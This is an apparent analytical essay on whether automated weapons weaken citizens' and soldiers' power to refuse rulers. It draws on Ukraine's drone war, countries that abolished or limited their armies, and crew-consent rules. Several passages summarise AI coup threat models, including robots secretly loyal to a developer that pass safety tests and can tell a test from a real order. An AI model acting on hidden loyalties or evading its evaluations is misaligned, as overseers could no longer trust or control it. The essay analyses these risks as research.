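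Citizens could pay for a serious force for a while. OSW estimates that a brigade needs about 2,500 FPV drones a month. The Security Service of Ukraine's *Fundraising for 10,000 kamikaze drones for Ukrainian defenders launched* describes an earlier appeal for UAH 235 million to buy 10,000 drones, or about $640 each. At that price, the $9.6 million that Prytula and Sternenko raised in a day would supply one brigade for about six months. But citizens would need factories willing to sell to them, and a government could forbid its own factories to do so.

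Other replies to the essay debate whether robots could control a hostile population at all. One reader argues that insurgents can deny a ruler most of a territory's resources unless the people there accept his authority or he is willing to kill or expel them. Another answers that popular support matters less once robots can guard the mines and factories needed to make more robots. They disagree partly about how much a ruler still needs people's work, which depends on more than drones.

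In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament stripped two anti-corruption agencies of their independence. Thousands of people protested, the European Union objected, and parliament reversed the change nine days later. This is the country's clearest wartime example of citizens restraining their government. Soldiers were among the critics, but the reversal did not require drone units to threaten to stop fighting.

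After the coup of February 2021 in Myanmar, resistance groups bought and built cheap drones with donated money and used them against the military government. In late 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies used drones heavily while capturing military posts and several towns. The army then acquired many more drones and jammers, began conscripting people in 2024, and retook some of the towns in 2025. China also pressed groups near its border to stop fighting. Drones gave the resistance an advantage, but the state could acquire them too and had more money to do so.

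### Armed volunteers outside state control

Ukraine also has good reasons to supervise armed volunteers. In 2014 volunteer battalions fought when the regular army was weak, and most of them joined the army, police or National Guard within about a year. Members of one police company, Tornado, later went to prison for torturing civilians. In July 2015 fighters from Right Sector, a nationalist group, fought a gun battle with police in the western town of Mukachevo.

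Drones could make this problem worse. Madison's militia needed broad public support to win, but one person with an FPV drone can kill from several kilometres away without persuading anyone else to join. Drug cartels in Mexico already drop explosives from drones on rivals, soldiers and villages. Cheap drones may help a small violent group more than a peaceful majority, because the majority already outnumbers it.

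## What happens when a constitution abolishes or limits the army?

Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has had no dictatorship or successful coup since, although its army was already weak and it could count on American protection. Abolition removes the force that a ruler could misuse, while a militia spreads it among citizens. Abolition also goes further than most legal limits on armies. England allowed a peacetime army if Parliament consented, and Switzerland's old ban on a federal standing army left the cantons' troops in place.

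### Why Costa Rica's victors disbanded the army

The last officer to seize power in Costa Rica did so in 1917 and fled the country in 1919. Civilian leaders then gradually cut the army's budget. In 1948 the army had about 300 soldiers and worked mainly as a political arm of the government, especially at elections, according to *Costa Rica cumple 78 años sin ejército* (Umaña Rojas, 2026).

In February 1948 a former president of Costa Rica, Rafael Calderón, lost an election, and his allies in Congress annulled the result. José Figueres, a coffee grower, raised a rebel force and won a six-week civil war. He had help from the Caribbean Legion, a group of foreign fighters who wanted to overthrow the region's dictators. That November his security minister, Colonel Edgar Cardona, proposed abolishing the army. Figueres's junta agreed, and on 1 December Figueres struck the wall of a barracks in the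 capital with a sledgehammer.

The political scientist Cristina Eguizábal argues in Americas Quarterly's *Why Did Costa Rica Really Abolish Its Military?* that Figueres mainly wanted to get rid of a potential rival. He disbanded his own troops as well as the army he had beaten. Abarca and Ramírez-Varas (2025), in *A Farewell to Arms*, add that the junta had first wanted to rebuild the armed forces. The United States was reluctant to let Figueres buy weapons unless he explained what they were for and dropped the Legion's campaign. Umaña Rojas points out that abolition also let him out of his commitment to the Legion. These motives are compatible, and Figueres could have had all of them without being a pacifist.

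Article 12 of Costa Rica's 1949 constitution abolishes the army "as a permanent institution" (*Costa Rica constitution*, translation from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). It allows the police forces needed for public order, and also military forces organised under a continental agreement or for national defence. Costa Rica could therefore legally raise an army in an emergency.

Any such force must obey the civil authorities and may not "deliberate or make statements", individually or collectively. This rule keeps officers out of politics, but it would also forbid a public letter like the one Israeli reserve pilots signed in 2023.

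### Invasions from Nicaragua

Armed exiles crossed the border from Nicaragua nine days after the sledgehammer ceremony. Figueres asked the American ambassador whether he could buy arms, and the ambassador promised to ask about 2,000 rifles and 100 light machine guns (Davis, 1948, *The Ambassador in Costa Rica (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). Costa Rica also invoked the Rio Treaty, which had been in force for eight days and under which American states treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The Organization of American States took no action on Costa Rica's request for an international force, according to a circular telegram from the U.S. State Department (1948). The government still repelled the invasion.

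In April 1949 Cardona, the colonel who had proposed abolishing the army, attempted a coup. It failed, but it showed that an officer could still find armed men to follow him after the army was disbanded.

The most serious test came in Figueres's second period in office. In 1954 Washington warned Nicaragua and its neighbours that it would honour the Rio Treaty if anyone attacked Costa Rica. That November it agreed to send six fighter planes to Panama in case it had to defend Costa Rica (Sparks, 1954, *Possible Attempt to Overthrow Figueres Government in Costa Rica*). In January 1955 rebels backed by Nicaragua's dictator, Anastasio Somoza, seized the town of Villa Quesada. With no army, Costa Rica relied on something close to a militia. Bank clerks and teachers put on volunteer reserve uniforms, drove there in trucks and jeeps, and retook the town (Time's *Costa Rica*).

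The volunteers could do little against aircraft, and the government first responded by mounting a machine gun in the cargo door of an airliner. Within days, the United States sold Costa Rica fighter planes on the OAS's recommendation, and about 300 rebels soon went back to Nicaragua, according to MIT's *Cascon Case NCR* (1999).

Abarca and Ramírez-Varas argue that the lack of an army saved Figueres in 1955, because his opponents had no Costa Rican officers to win over and had to rely on Somoza. Their argument is plausible, but Figueres also needed Washington's goodwill. Seven months earlier, the United States had helped overthrow the elected government of Guatemala, whose army would not defend it.

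### Did abolition make Costa Rica richer?

Nobody can observe a Costa Rica that kept its army, so Abarca and Ramírez-Varas built a substitute from 14 other Latin American countries. Using a method called synthetic control, they gave each country a share between zero and one, with the shares adding up to one. They chose the shares that made the mix most resemble Costa Rica from 1920 to 1949 on 15 characteristics, such as school enrolment, cars per person and export prices. The closest mix was the one with the smallest sum of squared differences, with some characteristics counting more than others. The later growth of this mix is an estimate of how Costa Rica would have grown without the changes of 1948 and 1949.

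More than 80 per cent of the mix that made up the synthetic country came from Central America, with Honduras contributing most, and the rest came from Chile and Uruguay. Costa Rica's income per person grew by 2.28 per cent a year from 1950 to 2010, compared with 1.46 per cent for the synthetic country. Over 60 years, that difference would make a country about 60 per cent richer.

Four alternative versions of the method gave differences of 0.51 to 0.89 points, and an earlier draft, Abarca and Ramírez (2017), reported 1.06. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size.

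The researchers also pretended that Costa Rica had abolished its army in 1945, and then that other countries had abolished theirs. Neither test produced a similar lasting gain. But with only 15 countries to compare, any one has a 1 in 15 chance of showing the largest gain by luck.

The cause of the gain is harder to establish. Costa Rica abolished its army around the same time that it ended a civil war, adopted a new constitution, nationalised its banks and expanded its welfare state. The researchers accept this and describe abolition as a catalyst for the other changes. Costa Rica's neighbours also had a very violent half-century, which probably slowed the growth of the synthetic country. Dropping one country at a time did not change the result, but that test is less useful if most of the neighbours did badly at the same time. Chile grew at the same rate as Costa Rica over the period, even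 though its army seized power in 1973 and ruled for more than 16 years.

The money Costa Rica saved on soldiers can explain only a small part of the later rise in its spending on infrastructure, health and education, which grew from 2.6 per cent of GDP in 1950 to 13.4 per cent in 1974. Public security made up 14 per cent of government spending in 1948, and total government spending was 9 per cent of GDP in 1950. Ending all security spending would therefore have saved about 1.3 per cent of GDP, which could have paid for about an eighth of the increase.

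The case for abolition therefore depends mostly on political stability. Abarca and Ramírez-Varas count 97 coups and coup attempts in Latin America between 1951 and 2010, only one of them in Costa Rica. But Mexico, which kept its army, had none. Costa Rica had also elected seven civilian presidents between 1920 and 1948, so strong civilian rule may have helped make abolition possible as well as resulting from it.

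### Panama and Haiti

In December 1989 the United States invaded Panama and removed General Manuel Noriega, who ruled through the Panama Defense Forces. The new government disbanded them and replaced them with a police force made up largely of former soldiers. A year later a former police chief led some of the force's officers in a revolt, and American troops put it down.

Panama banned the army in its constitution in 1994. The same article obliges all Panamanians to take up arms to defend the country's independence and territory, which keeps the old militia duty, although the state doesn't train citizens for it. The article allows temporary special police to protect the borders against an outside threat. Since 2008 Panama has had a permanent border service with military weapons and training.

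Haiti's army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991, less than eight months after he took office. An American-led force brought him back in 1994, and he disbanded the army of about 7,000 the next year. But he never changed the constitution, which still provided for armed forces. Many of the soldiers lost their income but kept their weapons, and some of them joined the rebellion that helped drive him out again in 2004.

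Haiti's president, Jovenel Moïse, restored the army in 2017 and didn't need to amend the constitution to do it. The army was still small when gangs took control of most of the capital in 2024. Haiti had removed an army that was dangerous to elected governments, but it never built a police force strong enough for the country to do without an army.

### Japan and Germany

The American-led occupation drafted Japan's 1946 constitution. Article 9 forbids the country to keep an army, a navy, an air force or any "other war potential" (quoted in Sakaiya, 2026, *Rethinking Japan’s Constitution for a New Era*). Japan nevertheless has Self-Defense Forces with more than 200,000 people, destroyers and fighter jets.

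When American troops left Japan for the Korean War in 1950, the occupation authorities ordered the Japanese government to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men, which became the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. Governments have argued that the minimum force needed for self-defence is not the "war potential" that Article 9 of the constitution bans. In 1973 a district court ruled that the forces were unconstitutional, but higher courts dismissed the case without ruling on that question. In 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 again so that Japan could, in limited circumstances, fight to defend an ally.

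Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to amend Article 9. Her Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) won two-thirds of the lower house in February 2026, but an amendment also needs two-thirds of the upper house, where her coalition lacks a majority, and then a referendum. The coalition partners also disagree about what to change, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026). The LDP would keep the present wording and add an article that mentions the Self-Defense Forces, while the Japan Innovation Party would delete the ban and establish a national defence force. Sakaiya notes that voters broadly support the military build-up but disagree with the ruling party about whether Article 9 needs to be amended.

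Article 9 has still had some effect, though it has limited Japan's use of force more than its possession of armed forces. Japan has not fought a war since 1945, and for decades its governments refused most military roles abroad.

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, mainly limits how the government may use the army. When parliament amended it in 1956 to allow armed forces, it required the budget to show their numbers and basic organisation. Under Article 87a, the government may use the armed forces for purposes other than defence only where the Basic Law expressly permits it. Since 1968, the Basic Law has permitted soldiers to fight organised, armed insurgents at home if the police cannot cope, but the government must withdraw the soldiers if either house of parliament demands it.

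Germany has reinterpreted its limits as well. In 1994 the Constitutional Court allowed combat missions abroad within alliances, provided the Bundestag approves each one. In 2012 it ruled that soldiers could use military weapons at home in an extreme catastrophe. In March 2025 parliament exempted defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from the constitutional limit on borrowing. A 1990 treaty caps German forces at 370,000, but that is about twice their present size.

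The German rules have probably held up better because they let the Bundestag refuse a mission, whereas Japanese cabinets have largely decided for themselves what counts as "war potential".

### Can armed police become the new army?

A classified American report of 1950 described Costa Rica's main police force, the Fuerza Pública, as performing "both military and police functions", according to Truthdig's *The Persistent Myth of Costa Rica’s Demilitarization*. In the 1980s the United States trained Costa Rican police while it backed rebels in Nicaragua. Figueres attended a protest against militarising the police, although he said the president probably had no choice because the country needed American aid (The Tico Times' *Is the sword still the enemy of freedom* (2014)).

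Costa Rica is now expanding its police mainly because of drug gangs. On 1 December 2026, the anniversary of the army's abolition, President Laura Fernández presided over the graduation of 953 new officers, more than three times the size of the old army. Opposition parties, students and unions held a protest for democracy the same day, according to La República's *Día de la Abolición del Ejército* (2026). The security ministry's budget was about 0.65 to 0.70 per cent of GDP in 2025. As the La Nación opinion article *Costa Rica abolió el ejército, no el deber de defenderse* points out, this is a larger share than Guatemala or Nicaragua spends on its military, though those countries also have to pay for police.

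Costa Rica's police have never taken power, and the country escaped the massacres that armies carried out in nearby countries, so Truthdig goes too far in calling its demilitarisation more myth than reality. But Article 12 of the constitution sets no limit on the number of police or on their weapons.

Abolishing the army also gives the police more power to protect the public by refusing orders. Dictators facing mass protests have usually turned to the army once the police could not cope, and a government without an army has no second force to send. But this also leaves no domestic force to stop the police if they revolt, which is why Panama needed American troops in 1990.

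### Would a ban on armies cover machines?

The authors of these constitutions were thinking of soldiers. On the wording alone, some of the bans would cover an automated force better than others, although courts could read them differently:

| Country | What the text restricts | How an automated force might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | A permanent army, and military forces for most purposes | Police could own the machines, or the government could say they were for national defence |
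| Panama | Having an army | Police or the border service could own them |
| Japan | Armed forces and "other war potential" | The words cover machines, but cabinets have read them narrowly |
| Germany | Uses that the Basic Law does not permit | The limits on use would still apply, but troop numbers would say little about strength |

Costa Rica's Article 12 probably bans a permanent fleet of armed drones under a military command, because an army can be an institution even if it has very few people. The same drones would be harder to challenge if they were under the police, because a court would have to decide that they were effectively a military force or that they went beyond the "necessary police forces" the article allows.

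Costa Rican judges have been willing to limit equipment as well as soldiers. The lawyer Zamora Bolaños describes his legal challenge to a government decision to allow uranium extraction and the manufacture of nuclear fuel and reactors for military uses. The Supreme Court annulled the decision and recognised a constitutional right to peace. Zamora Bolaños also complains that the court later did not stop the government from arming the police more heavily.

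Since 2025, Haiti's government has attacked gangs with small explosive drones, with help from foreign contractors, and has killed hundreds of people. A ban on armies would not obviously have stopped this, because the government was using the drones for policing and needed few people to do it.

Machines could also weaken the protection that abolition gives by making it faster to rebuild armed force. A government that wants to rebuild an ordinary army has to recruit and train thousands of people, which gives voters and judges time to object. It could buy armed drones for an existing police force much faster and with far fewer recruits.

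## How far have machines reduced the need for soldiers?

In Ukraine, drones and robots have helped thin the infantry in forward positions to about five or six people per kilometre. Yet the country's armed forces still have about a million people and can't find enough soldiers. So far, machines have mostly moved people away from the front rather than out of the army. But people's power to stop an operation by refusing to take part depends on how many willing people that operation needs, and that number could fall quickly even while the army stays large.

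### What drones and ground robots do in Ukraine

In Ukraine, aerial drones do most of the killing and surveillance. Rob Lee, an American analyst and former Marine, said in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that the head surgeon of a corps defending Pokrovsk attributed about 2 per cent of his casualties to small arms. Heavy drones also drop almost all the food, water and ammunition that some forward positions receive.

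Ground robots mostly carry supplies and people. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that Ukraine's robots had completed more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026. The monthly total passed 25,000 that month, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 per cent of robot tasks were supply or evacuation, and only 2 per cent were combat. The brigade's robots delivered 300 tons in January 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier. Elsewhere, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots failed to reach him before a seventh brought him back alive.

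Robots have also fought without soldiers beside them. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a robot with a machine gun to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, which commandos had raided two years earlier. According to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, Ukrainian officers say another armed robot held a position for 45 days, though people controlled it remotely and it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours. By April 2026 robots had captured a Russian position, but RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) cautioned against expecting "real-life Terminators" yet. Russian drones stopped a later attack by 28 armed robots, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026).

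Nearly all these machines have human operators, and each additional drone generally requires another operator. Bidochko cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics that at most 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. A Ukrainian robot recently drove itself almost 20 kilometres, but soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand, and the crew still watched for mines and Russian drones (Mukhina 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). The manufacturer Tencore says its AI drove robots along a front-line route for 17 hours in the world's first such operation. Katola (2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*) notes that in November the company had called its first combat mission only "maybe" a world first.

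There is little public evidence that humanoid robots have done a soldier's job in combat, though Foundation, an American start-up, says it sent two to Ukraine for testing in early 2026. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites a rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. The robots would also need much better technology to match people at every task.

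On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Officials want to choose its commander by 7 January 2027 and have it working at a basic level by 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Creating the command requires legislation, but the officials wrote that if Congress did not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Their plans include new military careers in robotics, which suggests the command will need many specialists at first.

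### Why both armies are short of infantry

Ukrainian infantrymen now spend most of their time underground. Lee described commanders telling them not to shoot unless Russian soldiers come within 20 or 30 metres, because firing reveals their position to Russian drones. Their main job is to watch, call in drones and keep the enemy from simply occupying the ground. They have to fight when the weather is too bad for drones to fly.

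A few hidden soldiers can hold a position that a larger, visible group would lose. *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026) describes two positions near Pokrovsk in January 2025. Six riflemen in two camouflaged holes held out for ten days. In a large open trench a few hundred metres away, Maurin's platoon lost its first eight men in less than a day.

But these few soldiers are hard to replace. Some brigades told Lee that their infantry spend at least three months in forward positions because the journey in or out is so dangerous, and none of the brigades he spoke to thought it had enough infantry. Some units are at half strength, according to ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026). In March the defence minister said that about 2 million men were evading service and 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left without permission.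 Evasion and desertion have not stopped the war, but they limit what the government can attempt and give it a strong reason to buy robots.

The shortage also weakens the defence that drones provide. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* describes how, in 2025, gaps in the Ukrainian line helped Russian soldiers slip through in groups of two to five. "Where there is no Ukrainian infantry, the enemies will be," a Ukrainian soldier said in CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth*.

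Russia needs infantry even more because it is trying to advance, and it loses many soldiers because it trains them poorly and disregards their lives. Its recruitment fell in 2026 even as it paid larger bonuses, according to The American Prospect. ISW's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* reported that Russia also lacks the skilled people to expand Rubicon, its elite drone organisation.

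### The front, the force and the power to refuse

Lee's estimate of five or six infantry per kilometre implies that only about 6,000 to 8,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the armed forces, hold forward positions along Ukraine's 1,250-kilometre front. Many others work close behind them, including drone crews. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* gives rough figures of 80,000 people in the drone programme, including 25,000 to 40,000 active combat pilots.

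The number of people at the front and the size of the whole force don't show how many soldiers would have to refuse orders for an operation to fail. Suppose an army has 40,000 soldiers, and only one in twenty would fire on a peaceful crowd. A ruler who can identify them has 2,000 willing soldiers. He can't clear the capital if that takes 5,000, but he can if machines cut the number needed to 500, even though the army is the same size and its soldiers are no more willing.

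Automation could also work in the soldiers' favour for a while. If only 600 people knew how to run the machines and an operation needed 500 of them, 101 refusals would stop it. Israel's reserve pilots had leverage for this reason in 2023. The advantage disappears once the ruler can train more operators or needs fewer.

Software that lets one person supervise many drones would reduce the number of soldiers needed. In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, Richard Drake argues that Western armies should adopt it because they lack the people to give every drone its own operator. Drake has run the British arm of Anduril, which sells such software, so he has an interest in its adoption. But the manpower problem is real, since some older military drones need as many as 150 to 200 people each, including pilots, targeting staff and maintenance crews.

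A Russian Rubicon detachment shows how unevenly the savings might fall. It has posts for 474 people and fields 54 strike teams, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia’s Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects*, which draws on research by Lee and the Ukrainian drone operator Dmytro Putiata. If one person could do the work of ten strike teams, the detachment would look like this:

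| Work | Posts now | Posts with one person for every ten strike teams |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 247 | 6 |
| Reconnaissance and defence against drones | 64 | 64 |
| Headquarters | 39 | 39 |
| Repair, supply, communications and medical care | 124 | 124 |
| Total | 474 | 233 |

The last column is illustrative and assumes that machines would also load and launch the drones. The detachment would shrink by half, but the number of people who could refuse to carry out a strike would fall by almost 98 per cent. The mechanics could still stop work, but drones already charged and loaded could fly without them for a while, perhaps long enough for a coup, which can be over in one night.

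### Could a ruler do without soldiers?

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators need soldiers to enforce their orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. AI systems that could do all this work and were loyal to one person would end that need. The paper considers AI that surpasses top human experts and can control robots as capable as soldiers, which is far beyond the machines now fighting in Ukraine.

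Some researchers think automating the armed forces is the most dangerous case, because one person could then stage a coup without persuading any soldiers to take part. That person would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

Military robots could be openly loyal to one person. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that they obey him, and developers might then train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. Robots could also be secretly loyal, if the head of an AI company had them built to pass every safety test and later obey him. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could seize robots that were loyal to the state, or a small group could use AI to design and build its own force quickly.

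The paper recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. The planned American command is hard to reconcile with this advice, since it would put drone forces under one officer. For now, though, that officer would depend on thousands of human operators.

Autocrats may want such machines because they distrust their own soldiers. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect Russia and China to pursue autonomous weapons partly for this reason. They infer this from the regimes' interests, without citing plans or statements, and use it to argue that the United States must develop such weapons too. But the motive is believable, since Iran's government kept its conscripts away from most of the killing in its latest crackdown. An autocrat with a robot army would still have to trust the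 engineers who built and updated it. He could watch a few engineers more easily than a whole army, but any one of them might be able to turn the machines against him.

### What a robot army would still need

Robots in Ukraine depend on a large human organisation. One brigade reported losing two to five ground robots a day, so it needs constant replacements. Russia jams the satellite links that guide many of them. Bidochko attributes Ukraine's success to trained operators, shared data, common standards and repair shops near the front more than to any particular robot. Automation works best with this kind of organisation behind it, and a ruler who seized power illegally might lose the cooperation of the people who run it. That would hurt him more in a long campaign of repression than in a quick coup.

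Fighting a war is also harder for machines than repressing protesters. Drake quotes two RUSI researchers who found that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks because the enemy keeps finding ways to stop them. Unarmed protesters have no jammers, and robots can cross city streets more easily than shell craters. A government might therefore be able to clear a square in its capital with machines that can't replace infantry in Ukraine.

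As AI improves, armies will probably need fewer mechanics, planners and data analysts. If robots could repair other robots while AI systems ordered parts, analysed video and planned operations, many of the 227 support, headquarters and reconnaissance posts left in the table could also be cut. The ruler would still need factories, chips and electricity. Whether these gave anyone a way to refuse him would depend on how many people ran them and whether they were in his own country.

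Holding a hostile population is a different problem, because besides controlling the streets, a government needs people to pay taxes, turn up for work and follow rules when nobody is watching. People do this much more readily for a government they consider legitimate. Robots could arrest the staff of a power station, but they couldn't make them run it well. Automating the army alone therefore doesn't remove the government's dependence on civilians. That dependence would weaken only if AI also did most civilian work, and Davidson and his colleagues argue that strikes might then have little effect. Some rulers already need little civilian work because they live on income from oil or mines.

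### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

AI could also strengthen the limit on rulers if developers built it to refuse unlawful orders, which human soldiers have often failed to do. A machine would not shoot because it was frightened or exhausted, as the young soldiers in Geneva and Ohio may have done, and a ruler could not threaten its family. Copies of one AI system would probably all respond to the same order in the same way, so they would not need to coordinate a refusal as soldiers do.

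But that uniformity is also dangerous, because someone who controls the software might need to change it only once, whereas a general who wants 10,000 soldiers to break the law has to win over or frighten many of them. When *AI-Enabled Coups* appeared in 2025, military AI followed instructions and left human operators to make sure the instructions were legal. Davidson and his colleagues want autonomous systems to refuse some orders even when a military leader insists they are lawful. They expect officers to be reluctant to trust machines with that decision and warn that a leader could use AI to write a convincing legal excuse.

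It can also be unclear whose orders are lawful. A machine in place of the Guardsmen at Little Rock would have had to determine that the president's order overrode the governor's.

Obeying the law is also a weaker protection than having a conscience. Slave patrols in the American South were legal, and a ruler who controls parliament and the courts can make new kinds of repression legal. A machine that followed the law perfectly would carry out this repression, whereas some soldiers might refuse.

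Inspectors could give a military AI thousands of unlawful orders in simulations before the army used it, which no army can do with its soldiers. This would catch many careless designs, but it might miss a system with a secret loyalty if the system could tell a test from a real order.

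## Could a state keep large human crews on purpose?

A state could make its armed machines depend on large human crews, but a requirement set by ordinary legislation probably wouldn't last long. Congress gave the American forces a permanent minimum size in 1996, changed it 26 times and repealed it in 2022. A requirement built into the machines would be harder to remove, because the machines would not work until enough people agreed.

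### What the crews would need

A minimum crew rule is a law requiring at least a set number of people to operate a force or weapon. It restrains a ruler only if the force or weapon can't work without them. If one officer can fly 50 drones and the law requires another 49 people to be present, the officer can still fly all the drones even if the others refuse to help.

Engineers could make a group of weapons actually require many people by dividing the digital key that unlocks it. With a technique called threshold cryptography, for example, at least 30 of 50 key-holders would have to act together to unlock the weapons. The United States has a simpler version of this requirement for its Minuteman nuclear missiles. To launch one, two officers in each of two underground control centres normally have to turn their keys.

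In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch these missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of training and later discharged him. It wanted crews to stop a rogue officer but not to block a president's order.

A crew meant to restrain a president would need members who might refuse orders. A lottery could draw them from every region, class and party, and regular rotation would stop a commander from gradually assembling an obedient group. But rotation breaks up friendships, and people who have just met find it harder to refuse together.

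Secret consent could help with that. If the machine showed only whether enough members had agreed, a commander couldn't tell who had refused, and members wouldn't need to know beforehand what the others would do. But secrecy would also shield an enemy agent on the crew, and it wouldn't protect anyone if the whole crew refused. Members would still need legal protection and a civilian income to go back to.

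The rule would also have to cover police, border guards and private contractors. Otherwise a ruler whose army crews refused orders could send police drones instead, much as Iran's government used other forces in its latest crackdown.

Outsiders would have to be able to check all this. Counting the crew is easy, but the software that requires their consent could be changed overnight. During an exercise, inspectors could give some crew members a surprise instruction to withhold consent, then see whether the machine still fired. This would reveal whether the requirement had lapsed, but it might miss a hidden override kept for a coup.

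### How many people have to agree

Suppose each member of a crew of five would obey an abusive order with probability 0.7, whatever the others did. If three people are enough to carry out the order, it succeeds when three, four or five obey. The chances of those outcomes are 31, 36 and 17 per cent, so the order succeeds about 84 per cent of the time. If all five are needed, it succeeds only about 17 per cent of the time.

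For a crew of n people who each obey with probability p, the chance that exactly j obey is C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. Adding this up for every j from the threshold to n gives the chance that the order succeeds:

| People who must obey | Each obeys with probability 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 84% | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 17% | 59% |
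| 600 of 1,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 750 of 1,000 | Almost 0 | Less than 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| 950 of 1,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

In a crew of 1,000, individual differences nearly cancel out. If each member has a 0.7 probability of obeying, about 700 obey, and the number almost never falls to 600. If the probability is 0.5, about 500 obey, and the chance of reaching 600 is less than one in a billion. The outcome in a large crew therefore depends on the typical member's attitude. Size gives almost no protection if the threshold is well below the share who would obey.

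The figure of 0.7 is only an illustration, but it is not absurdly high. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, 26 of 40 ordinary people obeyed instructions to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum level.

Requiring more of the crew to cooperate gives more protection against abusive orders but can also stop lawful ones. Suppose each person fails to respond to a lawful order 1 per cent of the time, perhaps because of illness or a broken radio. If everyone is needed, a crew of five would still work 95 per cent of the time, but a crew of 1,000 would almost never work. Requiring only 950 of the 1,000 would let lawful orders through and still block an abusive order that nine in ten would obey. But 51 people could then stop any order they disliked, and an enemy who killed 51 would disable the force.

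Replacing crew members who refuse can undo much of the protection. If a commander can replace each refuser once with someone from the same population, the chance of filling any one post with an obedient person rises from 70 to 91 per cent, and the chance of filling all five posts this way rises from 17 to 62 per cent. An effective rule would therefore have to make replacement slow.

The model also assumes that members decide independently, which is unlikely when they share loyalties or receive the same orders. Suppose that half the time they all trust the ruler and each obeys with probability 0.9, and the rest of the time they all distrust him and each obeys with probability 0.5. The average probability is still 0.7, but an order that needs 750 of 1,000 people now succeeds about half the time, compared with less than 0.1 per cent of the time if they decided independently.

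A ruler can create this kind of agreement by giving soldiers only official news, as China's leaders did in 1989. He could also split an abusive order into tasks that look harmless, so that one crew tracks phones, another closes roads and a third moves robots into position. Recruiting crews widely and letting them get outside news would help, but would not make their decisions fully independent.

### Four kinds of rule

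A state could try to preserve the power of refusal in several ways. The numbers in this table are only examples:

| Rule | Example | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum troop numbers | At least 200,000 people in uniform | Keeps trained people available | The machines may work without them |
| Minimum crew rule | Consent from 750 of 1,000 people to use a group of weapons | Lets a crew stop a particular operation | Someone could secretly change the software |
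| Citizen-held share of drones | Local militia units hold 40 per cent of armed drones | Gives citizens a force of their own | They may depend on the state for parts, signals and software |
| Universal technical training | Every young person learns to fly, repair and inspect drones | Provides many possible crew members and inspectors | Makes each operator easier to replace |

A minimum troop number is the easiest rule to write and check, and keeping 100,000 extra part-time soldiers might be affordable. But a minimum is probably the weakest rule, because a government could meet it and still send machines instead of the soldiers.

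Giving citizens a share of the drones would require a way to measure fighting power. Otherwise, the government could meet its quota with its oldest models. Local units might also turn their weapons on their neighbours, as militiamen did in Wilmington in 1898.

Universal training works best alongside a rule requiring large crews. By itself, it might weaken operators by making them easier to replace. Israel's reserve pilots had leverage because their skills were scarce. If many crew members had to consent before force was used, universal training would let a lottery choose crews from the whole public.

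### Minimum troop numbers in American law

Congress lowered the permanent minimum size of the U.S. Army as the Army shrank, so the minimum did not keep the Army large. An earlier version of the law, the U.S. Code's *Permanent end strength levels to support two major regional contingencies*, required at least 532,400 soldiers so that the country could fight two major regional wars at nearly the same time. The version in the U.S. Code's *Permanent end strength levels to support the National Defense Strategy* (2021) required 485,000. This minimum applied "unless otherwise provided by law", so Congress could always set a lower one.

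Congress repealed the Army's minimum troop level in December 2022, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*Active Duty*, 2024). The Army had just missed its recruiting target by about 15,000. For the next fiscal year, Congress authorised an Army of 452,000, 33,000 below the old minimum.

Congress still sets minimum and maximum troop strengths each year. The defense secretary can depart from them by up to 3 per cent, and poor recruiting can leave a service below its minimum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In 2023 a Senate committee recommended smaller forces than the Pentagon wanted, to avoid legislating "unreachable" numbers. A country without conscription can't guarantee enough recruits by setting a minimum in law.

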